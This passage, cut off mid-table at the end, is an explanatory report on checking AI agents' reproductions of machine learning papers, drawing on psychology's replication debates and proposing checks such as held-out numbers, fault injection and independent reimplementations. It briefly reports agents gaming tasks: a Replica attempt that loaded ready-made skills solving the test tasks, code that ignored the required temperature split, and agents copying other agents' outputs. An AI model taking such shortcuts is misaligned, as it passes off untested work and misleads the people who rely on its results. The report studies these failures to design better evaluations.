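Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) was a public challenge that ran from July 15 to August 2. Participants chose a paper, had a coding agent test its claims, and published a logbook of the results, which a language model judged. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge found that 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced and that 51% had at least one verified claim. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

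Many of the other claims remained inconclusive because code or data were missing or the test was too small. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* told agents to attempt a reproduction even for papers with no released code or data. An agent that couldn't run the real experiment could try a smaller one, but had to label it "toy". It could also replace a closed model with a similar open one, if the model wasn't the paper's contribution. This didn't count as a toy experiment, although a different model can easily give a different number.

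Comparing a very small experiment's result with a published number can establish little. To test a paper about where honesty emerges in models during reinforcement learning, JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 five mathematics problems. It solved two, or 40%, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points, and the experiment involved no training. The logbook rightly claimed only toy-scale results.

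*Falsification logbook* is an entry about REL, a benchmark of relational reasoning. The REL paper reported that scores on one part fell by 45% as the problems became more complex. From the paper's own data, the participant calculated a fall of 26.13 points, or 35.19%. The calculation didn't involve running a model, so neither seeds nor hardware could explain the difference. If the participant read the data correctly, the reported 45% is inconsistent with the paper's own data.

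Abid also describes confirmed problems that took more work to find, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function that differed between the theory and the code, and padding that distorted an evaluation. Authors confirmed several of the findings and began corrections. But some of the supposed falsifications were wrong, so a participant's verdict of "falsified" isn't enough on its own.

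Teams also disagreed with each other. Abid counts 242 papers with conflicting results. A commenter under a post by ProCreations, who was second on the leaderboard, found 405 claims in the published verdicts that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. The same model judged every logbook.

In one of these cases, a mathematical result was supposed to hold for a range of values up to and including 2/3. One team tested four values well inside the range, saw a miss near the boundary, attributed it to slow convergence, and received a verdict of verified. ProCreations tested 2/3 itself, found that the result failed, and received a verdict of falsified. Both verdicts matched the evidence in the teams' logbooks, but the second test was better because it checked the case most likely to fail.

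The other project came from SAI, a company that reviews research. It used agents to examine all 168 papers that ICML had chosen for oral presentation, about 0.7% of submissions. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report, SAI completed 105 reproductions. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80% in only eight.

A second report, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), gives the same two counts but takes them from the 92 papers with at least five testable claims. It says the other 58 could not be reproduced, which is misleading because SAI may have reproduced up to 40% of the claims in those papers, and a claim it didn't reproduce isn't necessarily false.

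SAI reproduced 28% to 30% of the median paper's claims, depending on the minimum number of testable claims required to include a paper. When SAI left out experiments that it hadn't run, had stopped early, or lacked the hardware for, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. A good part of the shortfall therefore came from the limits of the review. SAI estimated that rerunning a paper in full would cost a median of about $8,900, and more than $100,000 for 17 of the papers.

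The remaining failures had different causes. Some code was missing files or no longer worked with current software, and four papers depended on models that are no longer available. These problems prevent a test but don't contradict the paper. SAI also found a paper that reported training 0.77% of a model's parameters, while the released version trained 6.31%. This is a contradiction unless the released version differs from the one used in the paper.

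The authors can often settle such questions. Gundersen and colleagues cite Edward Raff's earlier attempt to reimplement the algorithms in 255 papers without using the original code. They report that his success rate rose from 63.5% to 84% after he contacted the authors.

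## What did psychology learn from judging replications by agreement with the original?

Psychologists were arguing about what a failure to match a published result shows long before AI agents started reproducing papers. Most of their attempts were replications with new participants, so chance could always explain part of a difference. But they also argued about whether the replicators had followed the method, whether the published figure was too high, and how close a result had to be to count as a match. Those three questions also arise when someone reimplements code.

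### One hundred studies and several ways to count

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported replications of 100 studies published in 2008 in three leading psychology journals. The collaboration's members asked the original authors for materials and comments, registered their plans before collecting data, and chose one key result from each study to compare.

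They compared effect sizes, which measure how strong an effect is. They converted most results to a correlation coefficient, r, which is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 if one perfectly predicts the other. The average r fell by about half, from 0.403 in the originals to 0.197 in the replications. The share of variation an effect accounts for is r squared, so an r of 0.4 accounts for 16% and an r of 0.2 for only 4%.

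Whether a study counts as replicated can depend on the criterion researchers use. In one of the 100 studies, Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler found that people cheated more after reading a text that denied free will. Their study had 30 participants and an effect of 0.50, while the replication had 58 participants and an effect of 0.10.

In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020), who later ran the study again, give a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.74 for the original and −0.17 to 0.35 for the replication. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated such an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

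| Criterion | The free-will study | Share of studies that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The replication found a statistically significant effect in the same direction | Fails, because the replication's interval includes zero | 36% |
| The replication's confidence interval contains the original effect | Fails, because 0.50 is above 0.35 | 47% |
| The two studies combined show a significant effect | Passes, with a combined effect of about 0.24 | 68% |

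The replication teams themselves judged 39% of the replications successful. If all the original effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 replications should have been statistically significant, but only 35 were.

Each of these percentages is a flawed measure of success. The 68% includes the original data, so it isn't an independent test. A replication with few participants can count toward the 47% even if it found almost nothing, because its wide interval may contain the original effect. A precise replication can fail the same test by finding a real but smaller effect. The psychologist Lakens (2016) called the confidence-interval figure "basically impossible to interpret" because it had no reliable benchmark.

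### Why the published effects were probably too large

Publication bias is the tendency for significant results to get published while others do not. Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result.

Suppose the true correlation is 0.20 and many teams each test it on 30 people. A result is significant only if the measured correlation is at least 0.36, and about 18% of the teams would get one that high by luck. If journals publish only those results, every published study overstates the correlation by at least 80%. A faithful replication will then usually find a lower one, just as a single run of a program usually scores below the best of ten runs.

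Publication bias also leads replicators to underestimate how many participants they need. A team that recruits 62 people has a 90% chance of finding a significant result if the true effect is 0.40, as published, but only about a 34% chance if it is 0.20. The Open Science Collaboration calculated that its replications had an average power (chance of detecting the effect) of 92%, but it used the published effect sizes.

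The pattern of successes fits this explanation. Of the replications, 63% were significant when the original evidence was very strong (p < 0.001), compared with 18% when the original result was only just significant (p > 0.04). The replication team's experience made little difference.

### How far apart can two faithful studies fall?

In *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) argued that the data were consistent with psychology being highly reproducible. They first asked how often faithful replications of true effects should fail by chance. If sampling error were the only source of difference, they wrote, 95% of replications should fall inside the original study's 95% confidence interval.

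That figure is too high, as Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016) pointed out in the project's reply. It would be right only if the replication had infinitely many participants, because normally both results contain sampling error. If the two studies are the same size, the standard deviation of the difference between their results is √2 times that of either result alone, and the expected rate is 83%.

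The collaboration had used a slightly different measure, whether the replication's interval contained the original effect. Given the actual sample sizes, the expected rate on that measure was 78.5%, but the observed rate was 41.1% in the 73 studies for which the collaboration made this calculation.

A prediction interval allows for the error in both studies. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, define it as the range of results to expect from a replication through sampling error alone. For correlations, the calculation first converts r to a scale on which the errors are roughly normal, where the original free-will result of 0.50 becomes 0.549. The standard error of the difference between the two studies is:

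√(1 ÷ (30 − 3) + 1 ÷ (58 − 3)) = 0.235

The 95% interval is 0.549 ± 1.96 × 0.235, or about 0.09 to 0.77 after conversion back to r. The replication's r of 0.10 is just inside that interval, so the free-will study replicated by this criterion, although the replication's effect was a fifth the size of the original and could easily have been zero.

*What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?* (Patil, Peng and Leek, 2016) found that 77% of the collaboration's replication effects fell within prediction intervals, compared with the headline replication rate of 36%.

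Of the replications, 77% didn't contradict the originals, but many of the originals were so imprecise that they were hard to contradict. *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science* (2015), a Simply Statistics post about the same reanalysis, noted that many of the studies had very small samples, which made it hard to separate failures from expected variation.

*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which a replication correctly finds no effect but counts as agreeing with a study that claimed one. This can happen because the prediction interval of a barely significant result often includes zero. Such an interval is a safe prediction, like Meehl's forecast that it would rain at some point in April.

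A larger replication can narrow the interval only so far, because the original estimate is still uncertain. Even with unlimited participants, the interval for the free-will study would run from about 0.15 to 0.74, which is the original's confidence interval.

### Did unfaithful methods cause the misses?

Gilbert and colleagues' other explanation was that many replications hadn't repeated the original study. In one original study, Israelis imagined the consequences of military service, but the replicators asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Another team used Italian participants to repeat a study of Americans' attitudes to African Americans.

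To estimate how much such differences matter, Gilbert and colleagues used an earlier project, Many Labs, in which 36 laboratories had all tried to repeat the same 16 studies. They treated each laboratory's result as an original and found that the other laboratories' results fell inside its confidence interval 65.5% of the time. At that rate, more than 34 of the collaboration's 100 replications should have failed even if every original effect was real.

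Anderson and colleagues replied that the mismatches in the two projects followed different patterns. When two Many Labs results disagreed, the second was larger about half the time. In the collaboration's data, only 5% of replications had confidence intervals entirely above the original effect. Random differences between laboratories should raise results as often as they lower them, so they can't explain why nearly all the collaboration's mismatches fell below the original effect.

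Unfaithful methods could still explain the failed replications if they mostly weakened the effects. For evidence, Gilbert and colleagues looked at whether the original authors had endorsed each replication plan. Replications with endorsed plans succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 15.4% for those without an endorsement.

The difference is large, but it doesn't show that poor plans caused the failures. As Anderson and colleagues noted, authors who doubted their own finding may have been less willing to endorse an attempt to repeat it. Of the authors who gave no endorsement, 18 had not replied and 11 had raised concerns. The original authors had also recommended or endorsed three of the six departures that Gilbert and colleagues used as examples, and the Italian replication had succeeded. Ratings of how closely each replication resembled its original were almost uncorrelated with success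 (r = 0.015).

Anderson and colleagues concluded that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic readings but did not yet justify either. In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, Gilbert and colleagues welcomed the part of that conclusion that rejected the pessimistic reading.

### Rerunning the disputed replications

Anderson and colleagues had suggested settling the question by revising the disputed plans, or protocols, until experts approved them and then running the studies again. Ebersole and colleagues did this in *Many Labs 5* for ten of the 11 studies whose original authors had raised concerns. They sent each revised protocol to expert reviewers, often the original authors. Several laboratories then ran both the old and revised protocols, with 13,955 participants in total. For half of the studies, they could randomly assign people to one protocol or the other.

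The table gives the effect sizes for four of the studies and the median for all ten.

| Study | Original | 2015 replication | Old protocol again | Revised protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free will and cheating | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Racial attitudes | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.16 |
| Reconciling after a conflict | 0.27 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Bargaining with angry or happy partners | 0.38 | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
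| Median of all ten | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The revisions made almost no difference on average. Depending on the analysis, effects were larger under the revised protocols by 0.002 or 0.014, with upper confidence limits of 0.04 and 0.05. The gap between the original and replication effects was about 0.3, so even an increase of 0.05 would close only a small part of it.

A few individual results are more encouraging for Gilbert and colleagues. Two of the ten effects were significant under the revised protocol, compared with none under the old one. The study of reconciliation produced a significantly larger effect after the team replaced the honeymoon with a story about a roommate, though the effect was still 67% smaller than the original, and one significant improvement among ten studies could be chance. But when the researchers moved the study of racial attitudes from Italy back to the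 United States, the effect was in the opposite direction from the original.

Ebersole and colleagues didn't conclude that fidelity is unimportant. The old protocols were already careful and used the original materials, so the experiment compared good plans with slightly better ones. If an original finding was a false positive, no improvement in method could make it replicate. The ten studies were also unusual because somebody had objected to each of them in advance.

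The 2015 replication of the free-will study agreed with the original by the prediction-interval criterion. In later, larger samples, with several hundred participants under each protocol, the effect was about a tenth of the published one.

### The experimenters' regress

A defender of the original findings could still say that the reviewers missed something and that a faithful protocol would have worked. Ebersole and colleagues admit they can't rule this out. But if getting the published result is the only evidence that a protocol is faithful, no experiment can count against that result.

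The sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the experimenters' regress in *Changing Order* (1985). His main example was the search for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space. Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large aluminium cylinders. Other groups built detectors and found no waves. Physicists couldn't tell whether those detectors were any good without knowing whether they should have detected waves, and they needed a good detector to find that out.

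Collins had also studied physicists who were trying to build a new kind of laser. None of them succeeded from written descriptions alone. They needed contact with somebody who had already built one, much as Raff's reimplementations went better after he wrote to the authors. But the regress did not arise with the laser, because people could tell without any theory whether it worked by seeing whether it vaporised concrete.

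The philosopher Allan Franklin replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that physicists can test a detector without knowing whether gravitational waves exist. Weber's critics calibrated their detectors by feeding in pulses of known energy and checking whether the detectors registered them. Weber's preferred analysis method was worse at finding these pulses than theirs. The critics also tried his method on their own data and still found no waves.

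They had other independent evidence. Weber had reported that his detector and another group's picked up signals at the same moments. It then turned out that the groups had recorded their data in different time zones, so the signals he had paired were more than four hours apart. The agreement couldn't have come from gravitational waves.

Collins answered that calibration itself assumes that the artificial pulses affect the detector as real waves would. That is a fair point, but physicists can examine this assumption without having to get the disputed result.

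Psychologists have a similar tool, the manipulation check, which tests whether a treatment had its intended immediate effect on participants. In the reconciliation study, these checks suggested that both protocols had created the intended situation, so the old protocol's near-zero effect is harder to blame on a failure to do so.

The regress arises in code when a grader treats every mismatch with the published number as proof of a bug and every match as proof of competence. The grader then can't learn whether the paper is right. To escape the regress, the grader needs to test the program without using the disputed number, for example on a small problem with a known answer.

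### Larger samples and a wider choice of criteria

SCORE, the newest large project in this field, covers the social and behavioural sciences. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part.

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report SCORE's replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. They found that 49.3% of the papers replicated when judged by statistical significance, and that the median effect fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. They also applied 12 other yes-or-no criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion.

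The criteria ranked differently in the two projects. In 2015, more studies passed the confidence-interval test (47%) than the significance test (36%). In SCORE, only 28.6% passed the confidence-interval test, the lowest rate of the 13 criteria. About 51% of SCORE replications fell inside the prediction interval, compared with 77% in the reanalysis of the 2015 data.

Sample size probably explains much of this. The median replication had about 70 participants in 2015 and 545 in SCORE, and the originals in SCORE were larger too. Larger samples narrow the intervals, so two results are less likely to agree just because the estimates are imprecise. They also make real effects more likely to reach significance. The projects covered different fields and years, though, so sample size may not be the only reason.

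The replicators' judgments of whether a study had replicated correlated at 0.98 with statistical significance, so they added very little to the significance test.

### Reanalysing the same data

Another part of SCORE is closer to what AI agents do. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), had analysts reproduce results from the original data. They started with 600 papers but could get the authors' data for only 146. The analysts ran the authors' code when it was supplied and wrote their own when it wasn't. For some papers, they also had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources.

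| What the analysts had | Papers, approximately | Exactly the same results | Exactly the same or within 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 83 | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| The authors' data, with new code | 22 | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Source data, with a new dataset and new code | 40 | 11.0% | 38.1% |

For p-values, the wider tolerance was a difference of 0.05 instead of 15%.

When the analysts wrote new code for the original data, the results for about 30% of the papers were close to the published ones but not identical. Sampling error can't explain the differences, because the people in the dataset were the same. Unless the analysis used random numbers or the paper contained a misprint, the new calculation must have differed from the old one. Under the 15% tolerance, all of these papers count as reproduced.

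Twenty-two papers is a small group, and authors who share code may also be more careful in other ways, so the table doesn't measure the effect of sharing code alone. The share of exact matches fell further, from 43.2% to 11.0%, when the analysts also had to rebuild the dataset. Analysts who start from source data have to reconstruct more of the authors' decisions, such as whom to exclude.

### What carries over to code

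Psychologists need wide intervals because they recruit new people for each replication. A reimplementation normally uses the same test data as the original, so it needs much less allowance for chance. Suppose a classifier scores 80% on 1,000 pictures. If a second team collected 1,000 new pictures, the 95% prediction interval would extend about 3.5 percentage points either side of that score. With the same pictures and the same trained model, the expected difference is zero. RECLAIM's default tolerance of 5% allows a difference of 4 points from a score of 80%, which is slightly more than a team would need even with an entirely new test set.

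Seed variance is machine learning's closest equivalent to sampling error, and the formula for prediction intervals works for it too. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a paper reports one run that wasn't chosen for its score. A single new run should fall within about 2.8 points of the published number 95% of the time. If the second team averages ten runs, the range narrows only to about 2.1 points, because the published number still comes from one run. The range would narrow further if the paper also reported an average over several runs.

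A tolerance calculated this way is better than a fixed 5%, but it has the weakness that psychologists found in prediction intervals. The noisier the original method, the wider the range, and the easier it is for a wrong program to produce a result inside it. The tolerance also assumes that the published run was typical. If the authors chose their best run, the target is too high, as it was for many effects in psychology.

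The Open Science Collaboration warned that if something other than the authors' theory explains an original finding, it can also explain a successful replication. Similarly, a reproduction can match a published number because both programs have the same leak between training and test data.

Disputes about fidelity are much easier to settle with code. Ebersole and colleagues needed nearly 14,000 participants to test whether better protocols would change ten results. If two programmers disagree about whether a detail matters, they can run the program both ways on the same data with the same seeds. They can also read the code, while psychologists have no complete record of what happened in a laboratory in 2008.

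## Which further checks separate faithful implementations from ones that only match?

Comparing final accuracy checks only the end result of a long computation. Graders can also compare other results, test parts of the program, read the code, or ask someone else to write it again. Each check finds different mistakes, and some take much more work than others.

### Numbers kept back for a final test

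If an agent has adjusted its program to reach one published number, a grader can test the program against another. Before the agent starts, the grader divides the paper's results into two groups. The agent uses the first group for debugging. The grader masks the second group and checks the program against it only after the agent has declared the program finished.

In an earlier example, an agent could try up to ten versions of a program until one matched, and the matching program had a 71% probability of being faithful. Suppose that, among programs that match the first number, 80% of faithful ones also match a held-out number, but only 5% of unfaithful ones do. Matching the held-out number then raises the probability to 98%. If 60% of the unfaithful ones also match it, the probability rises only to 77%.

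A good held-out number would therefore change if the program had a mistake the first number didn't reveal. The number also needs to be unambiguous. For example, Yang and colleagues report SharpZO's accuracy on a collection of pet photographs as 94.06% in one table and 93.46% in another. With a narrow tolerance, a program could match one and miss the other.

Each held-out number requires at least one more experiment, and the agent has fewer numbers to debug with. The grader can use each held-out number only once, because it becomes an ordinary target if the agent learns that it missed and tries again. Held-out numbers don't help if the model memorized them in training, or if the new program repeats an error in the original.

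### Patterns across conditions

Comparing two versions of a program can reveal a mistake that neither version's accuracy would reveal on its own. Papers often include ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method to see how much it matters. A reproducer can run the same ablation and check whether the result changes by about as much as it did in the paper.

SharpZO's pruning rule is a good candidate for a further check. With half of the 512 numbers pruned, Yang and colleagues got 79.42% accuracy with their own rule and 76.12% with the ordinary one. If an agent's program uses the ordinary rule by mistake, its accuracy may still be within 5% of the target, but switching to the ordinary rule will not lower it.

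When 10% of the numbers are pruned, the difference is only 0.84 points, which random variation could easily hide, so that version of the ablation would be a much weaker test.

Learning curves, which show how accuracy changes during training, take almost no effort to record. On EuroSAT, SharpZO's first stage learned faster and reached higher accuracy when it accounted for worse results at nearby parameter values. A reproducer comparing curves has to notice that Yang and colleagues fixed the switch to the second stage at 500 steps for this experiment. Normally the switch is automatic and usually happens within 100 steps.

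Ablations and curves do not reveal errors that affect every version equally. If a program picks its checkpoint on the test set, both accuracies in an ablation may rise by the same amount, leaving the difference unchanged. Comparing the ranking of several methods has the same weakness and also requires the reproducer to get every rival method working.

### Testing the parts

Small tests of individual parts can find errors that training would hide. SharpZO estimates how the loss changes with each number w by moving it slightly up and down:

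Estimated slope = [L(w + μ) − L(w − μ)] ÷ 2μ

Here L is the loss and μ is the size of the move. A programmer can test this code on a function with a known slope, such as L(w) = w², which has a slope of 6 at w = 3. With μ = 0.001, the correct code gives (9.006001 − 8.994001) ÷ 0.002 = 6. Code that mistakenly divides by μ instead of 2μ gives 12.

In the second stage, that mistake has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. An agent that tuned the learning rate would probably halve it and get the right accuracy without noticing the error.

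When a reference implementation exists, a tester can run it and the reproduction on the same input and compare their outputs. Salunkhe and colleagues describe a RECLAIM run in which the agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rewrote the original authors' scoring program because it needed too much memory, then checked the new version against the old one. On another paper, the same agent replaced a software package with its own version without validating it, and the auditor disqualified the result.

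A short trial run mainly shows that the program doesn't crash, so it is not a substitute for such a test. Agents did a trial run in 45 of the 73 successful RECLAIM runs (62%), but also in 148 of the 299 failed ones (49%).

Component tests usually take seconds to run, but somebody has to write them. They can miss mistakes in how the parts fit together. A new component may have no reference to test against. If the same agent writes the code and the test, it can misread the paper the same way in both.

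### Tracing the numbers and reading the code

Provenance checks, like the audit in RECLAIM, are good at finding copied results and mislabelled values, but they can't show that the program was correct, because a faulty program also produces genuine logs.

A reviewer has to compare the code with the paper to find out whether the program carries out the described method. This can reveal a wrong setting that barely affects any result, such as a scaling factor of 0.05 instead of 0.1. The comparison takes a person hours. Models are cheaper, but SciCoQA showed that they miss many mismatches.

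A reviewer also needs to list what the paper leaves unclear. SharpZO switches to its second stage when validation accuracy has failed to improve by more than 0.01 for ten steps. That threshold is one percentage point if the program stores accuracy as a fraction, but only a hundredth of a point if it stores a percentage. Either reading fits the text, so the reproducer should try both and report whether the choice affects the results.

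### Planting known errors

In fault injection, a researcher would plant one error at a time in a correct program and run each faulty version. The fraction that still match the published number estimates P(M | U), the probability that an unfaithful implementation matches, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Running the correct program with different seeds estimates the numerator.

Suppose a researcher plants one error in each of 40 copies of a correct program, and 12 of the faulty copies still match the published number, a false match rate of 30%. The correct program matches in 16 of 20 runs, or 80%. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7. If a program had a 50% chance of being faithful before the test, a match raises that to 73%.

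The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the list of errors represents the mistakes agents actually make. If the 12 errors that didn't prevent a match account for half of those mistakes, the false match rate is 50%, not 30%. A short list also makes the estimate very uncertain. Even if none of 20 randomly chosen errors led to a match, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

Papi and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by putting three real bugs back into their speech program. The altered SharpZO settings, which all matched under the 5% tolerance, also work as a rough fault injection.

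Researchers can use the same planted errors to measure the other checks. If a code reviewer finds 30 of the 40 errors and the component tests find eight of the remaining ten, both checks miss only two. Most of the work is running the experiment again for every error, which is easy for a small classifier but takes a great deal of compute for a large language model. The method also requires a program that is already correct, so papers with working code are the best place to start.

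### Can a second reimplementation confirm the first?

If two people write the same program separately and get the same result, it may seem unlikely that both made the same mistake. Engineers applied this idea when they proposed running several separately written programs side by side and accepting the majority's answer, which works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

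*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes Knight and Leveson's experiment and repeats it with AI agents. In the original, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification without communicating, and every program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

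If two programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, both should fail on only one in a million. The students' programs failed together significantly more often than independence predicted. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would probably do little to prevent such shared failures.

Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to agents built on 23 models, each writing in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed all 200 tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of those 48 programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the errors could be traced to weaknesses in the specification. Similarly, agents that reimplement a paper are most likely to share a mistake where the text is unclear, which is where a second implementation would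 be most useful.

A second program still helps. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of three programs, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But the benefit depends on who writes the programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. Majority votes among three or five programs achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30%. Changing the programming language or the prompt mattered much less than changing the model.

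Different models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models on questions with three wrong answers each, so two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Models from the same developer tended to agree more on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models.

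In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. These percentages don't apply directly to reimplementations, because a program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer.

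Agreement between two agents is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same errors. Suppose a paper allows two readings of a step, and each agent chooses the wrong one 30% of the time. Two independent agents are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 49 of 58 cases, or 84%. If two agents built on the same model always make the same choice, they are right 70% of the time, the same as one agent. If they share a choice half the time and otherwise choose independently, they are right in 75% of the cases where they agree.

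Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, found that an agent's choice of method can depend strongly on its underlying model. They gave 150 Claude agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses to test. For one hypothesis about market efficiency, all 50 agents built on Opus 4.6 used a measure called the variance ratio, while 87% of the 100 built on Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation. Someone who ran only the Opus agents would have seen complete agreement on a choice that other analysts make differently.

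Agents also have to work separately. In trial runs without isolation, some found and copied other agents' outputs. After the agents in the main experiment saw five highly rated reports, many switched to the measures in those reports, and their results moved much closer together. Gao and Xiao attribute most of this convergence to imitation.

Ten matching programs from one model should count as little more evidence than a single program. Disagreement between them is more useful, since it often points to a bug or an unclear passage in the paper. For stronger confirmation, a grader can use models from different developers, run them separately, and give each one only the paper.

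### Replica: a hidden figure and five scores

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, argue that "perfectly reproducing the plot is not the same as a successful replication". Their benchmark, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its use in science. In each task, an agent gets a paper with one results figure removed and must reproduce that figure by running its own experiment. The agent has one hour and one-seventh of a GPU, so it often has to design a smaller version of the original experiment.

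A language model judges each attempt on five dimensions:

1. How closely the new figure resembles the original.
2. How well the result supports the paper's claim.
3. Whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes.
4. How well the agent used its computing budget.
5. Whether the agent followed its instructions and avoided cheating.

Another model writes a rubric for each task. It isn't shown the original figure either, so that the rubric focuses on the paper's claims rather than details such as exact values. The judge is given the figure, the agent's code and a record of the agent's work, and it has ten minutes and can rerun the code.

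Some attempts show why the third dimension is needed. One task came from a paper on Voyager, an agent that learns skills while exploring a game and then uses them on new tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's best attempt started with a library of ready-made skills, including ones that solved the test tasks, so it did not test whether learned skills transfer. In a materials science task, a GPT-5.5 agent was supposed to train a model on low-temperature data and test it on high-temperature data, but its code generated both datasets with a function that had no temperature setting.

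Falck and colleagues chose these examples from the tasks where their own agent, Faraday, had the largest lead, so the examples don't show how common such shortcuts are.

The judge scores each dimension from 0 to 1 and averages the scores, so an attempt that scores 0 for implementation and 1 for everything else would still get 0.8. A bad implementation would probably lower other scores as well, but a reader who cares about fidelity should look at the implementation score separately. Removing the figure isn't a complete safeguard either, because the agents have internet access and could look up the original.

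To test the judge, Falck and colleagues asked PhD holders and PhD students to rank attempts at the same task. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones, and −1 for opposite ones. If there are no ties, (1 + tau) ÷ 2 is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order.

| Comparison | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order, if there are no ties |
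|---|---|---|
| The judge and a person | 0.19 | About 60% |
| A simpler judge, with the same prompt for every task, and a person | 0.15 | About 58% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| The judge, run twice | 0.66 | 83% |

The judge agreed with people only a little more often than chance, but people didn't agree much with each other either. Falck and colleagues deliberately picked the tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. The judge was much more consistent with itself than with people, so rerunning it reduces random noise but doesn't show that the scores are right.

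### Matching as the first of four gates

After the experiment with 150 agents, Gao and Xiao built a system for testing how much a published finding depends on its authors' choices, and applied it to ten studies from a management journal. No agent in the system reviews its own work. Matching the published number is only the first of four checks, and the system stops if a study fails any of them.

- Reproduction: an agent has to get within 15% of the paper's headline estimates, either by running the authors' code or by writing new code.
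- Coverage of choices: one agent lists other ways to do the analysis, and another rates each as valid, questionable or invalid. A script checks that every option has a rating and that the second agent has chosen the test of statistical significance before anyone sees a result.
- Code review: a separate agent checks the code for the alternative analyses. The study can't pass while the code has an unresolved "blocker", meaning an error that makes its results untrustworthy.
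- Report: every number in the final report has to come from the checked scripts.

All ten studies passed the first gate, with differences no larger than ordinary rounding in most cases. The code reviewers then found five blockers and 41 other major problems. One agent had described an invalid procedure as a randomization test. Another had written a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, but had let the real effect contaminate it. Gao and Xiao write that both errors "would have produced plausible numbers".

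A similar problem affected a study of a policy that began on a particular date. The agents repeated the analysis with false start dates to see how often an effect as large as the real one appeared by chance. Many of the false dates were so close to the real one that the data around them included the actual change. The p-value for the median estimate was 0.09 with the original false dates and 0.035 after the agents moved them further away.

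These errors were in the code for the new analyses, not in the reproductions. They show that a system can match every published result and still write faulty code for the next step, but not that any of the ten matching reproductions was unfaithful.

The second gate revealed problems that an exact reproduction would repeat. In three studies, the agents rated a choice behind the paper's headline result as invalid. One of these studies calculated uncertainty as if smaller units had received the treatment separately, although it was given to whole regions. When the agents did the calculation by region, the p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.15.

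The later gates require more judgment than the first. A model from another company repeated the whole process and reproduced all ten studies, but it reached the same overall verdict on only six. Most of the disagreements were about which statistical test to use.

Some warnings will also be false. Liu and colleagues used a similar approach on cancer studies, testing alternative analyses only for findings that their agent had fully reproduced. It flagged 55 of 579 findings as potentially sensitive to a reasonable change. Experts reviewed ten of these and decided that nine showed no important change under a defensible alternative. The tenth needed more review.

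Gao and Xiao's system cost between $28 and $96 per paper. They don't know its false-alarm rate, and say that measuring its accuracy will require a larger test set, including cases with deliberately planted weaknesses (a form of fault injection).

### A protocol for the EuroSAT example

Suppose again that an agent has to implement SharpZO from the paper, without the original code. The table gives a short protocol for checking the agent's implementation. Steps marked "Suggested here" are proposals, not procedures from a published study.

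| Step | What to do | What it could reveal | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
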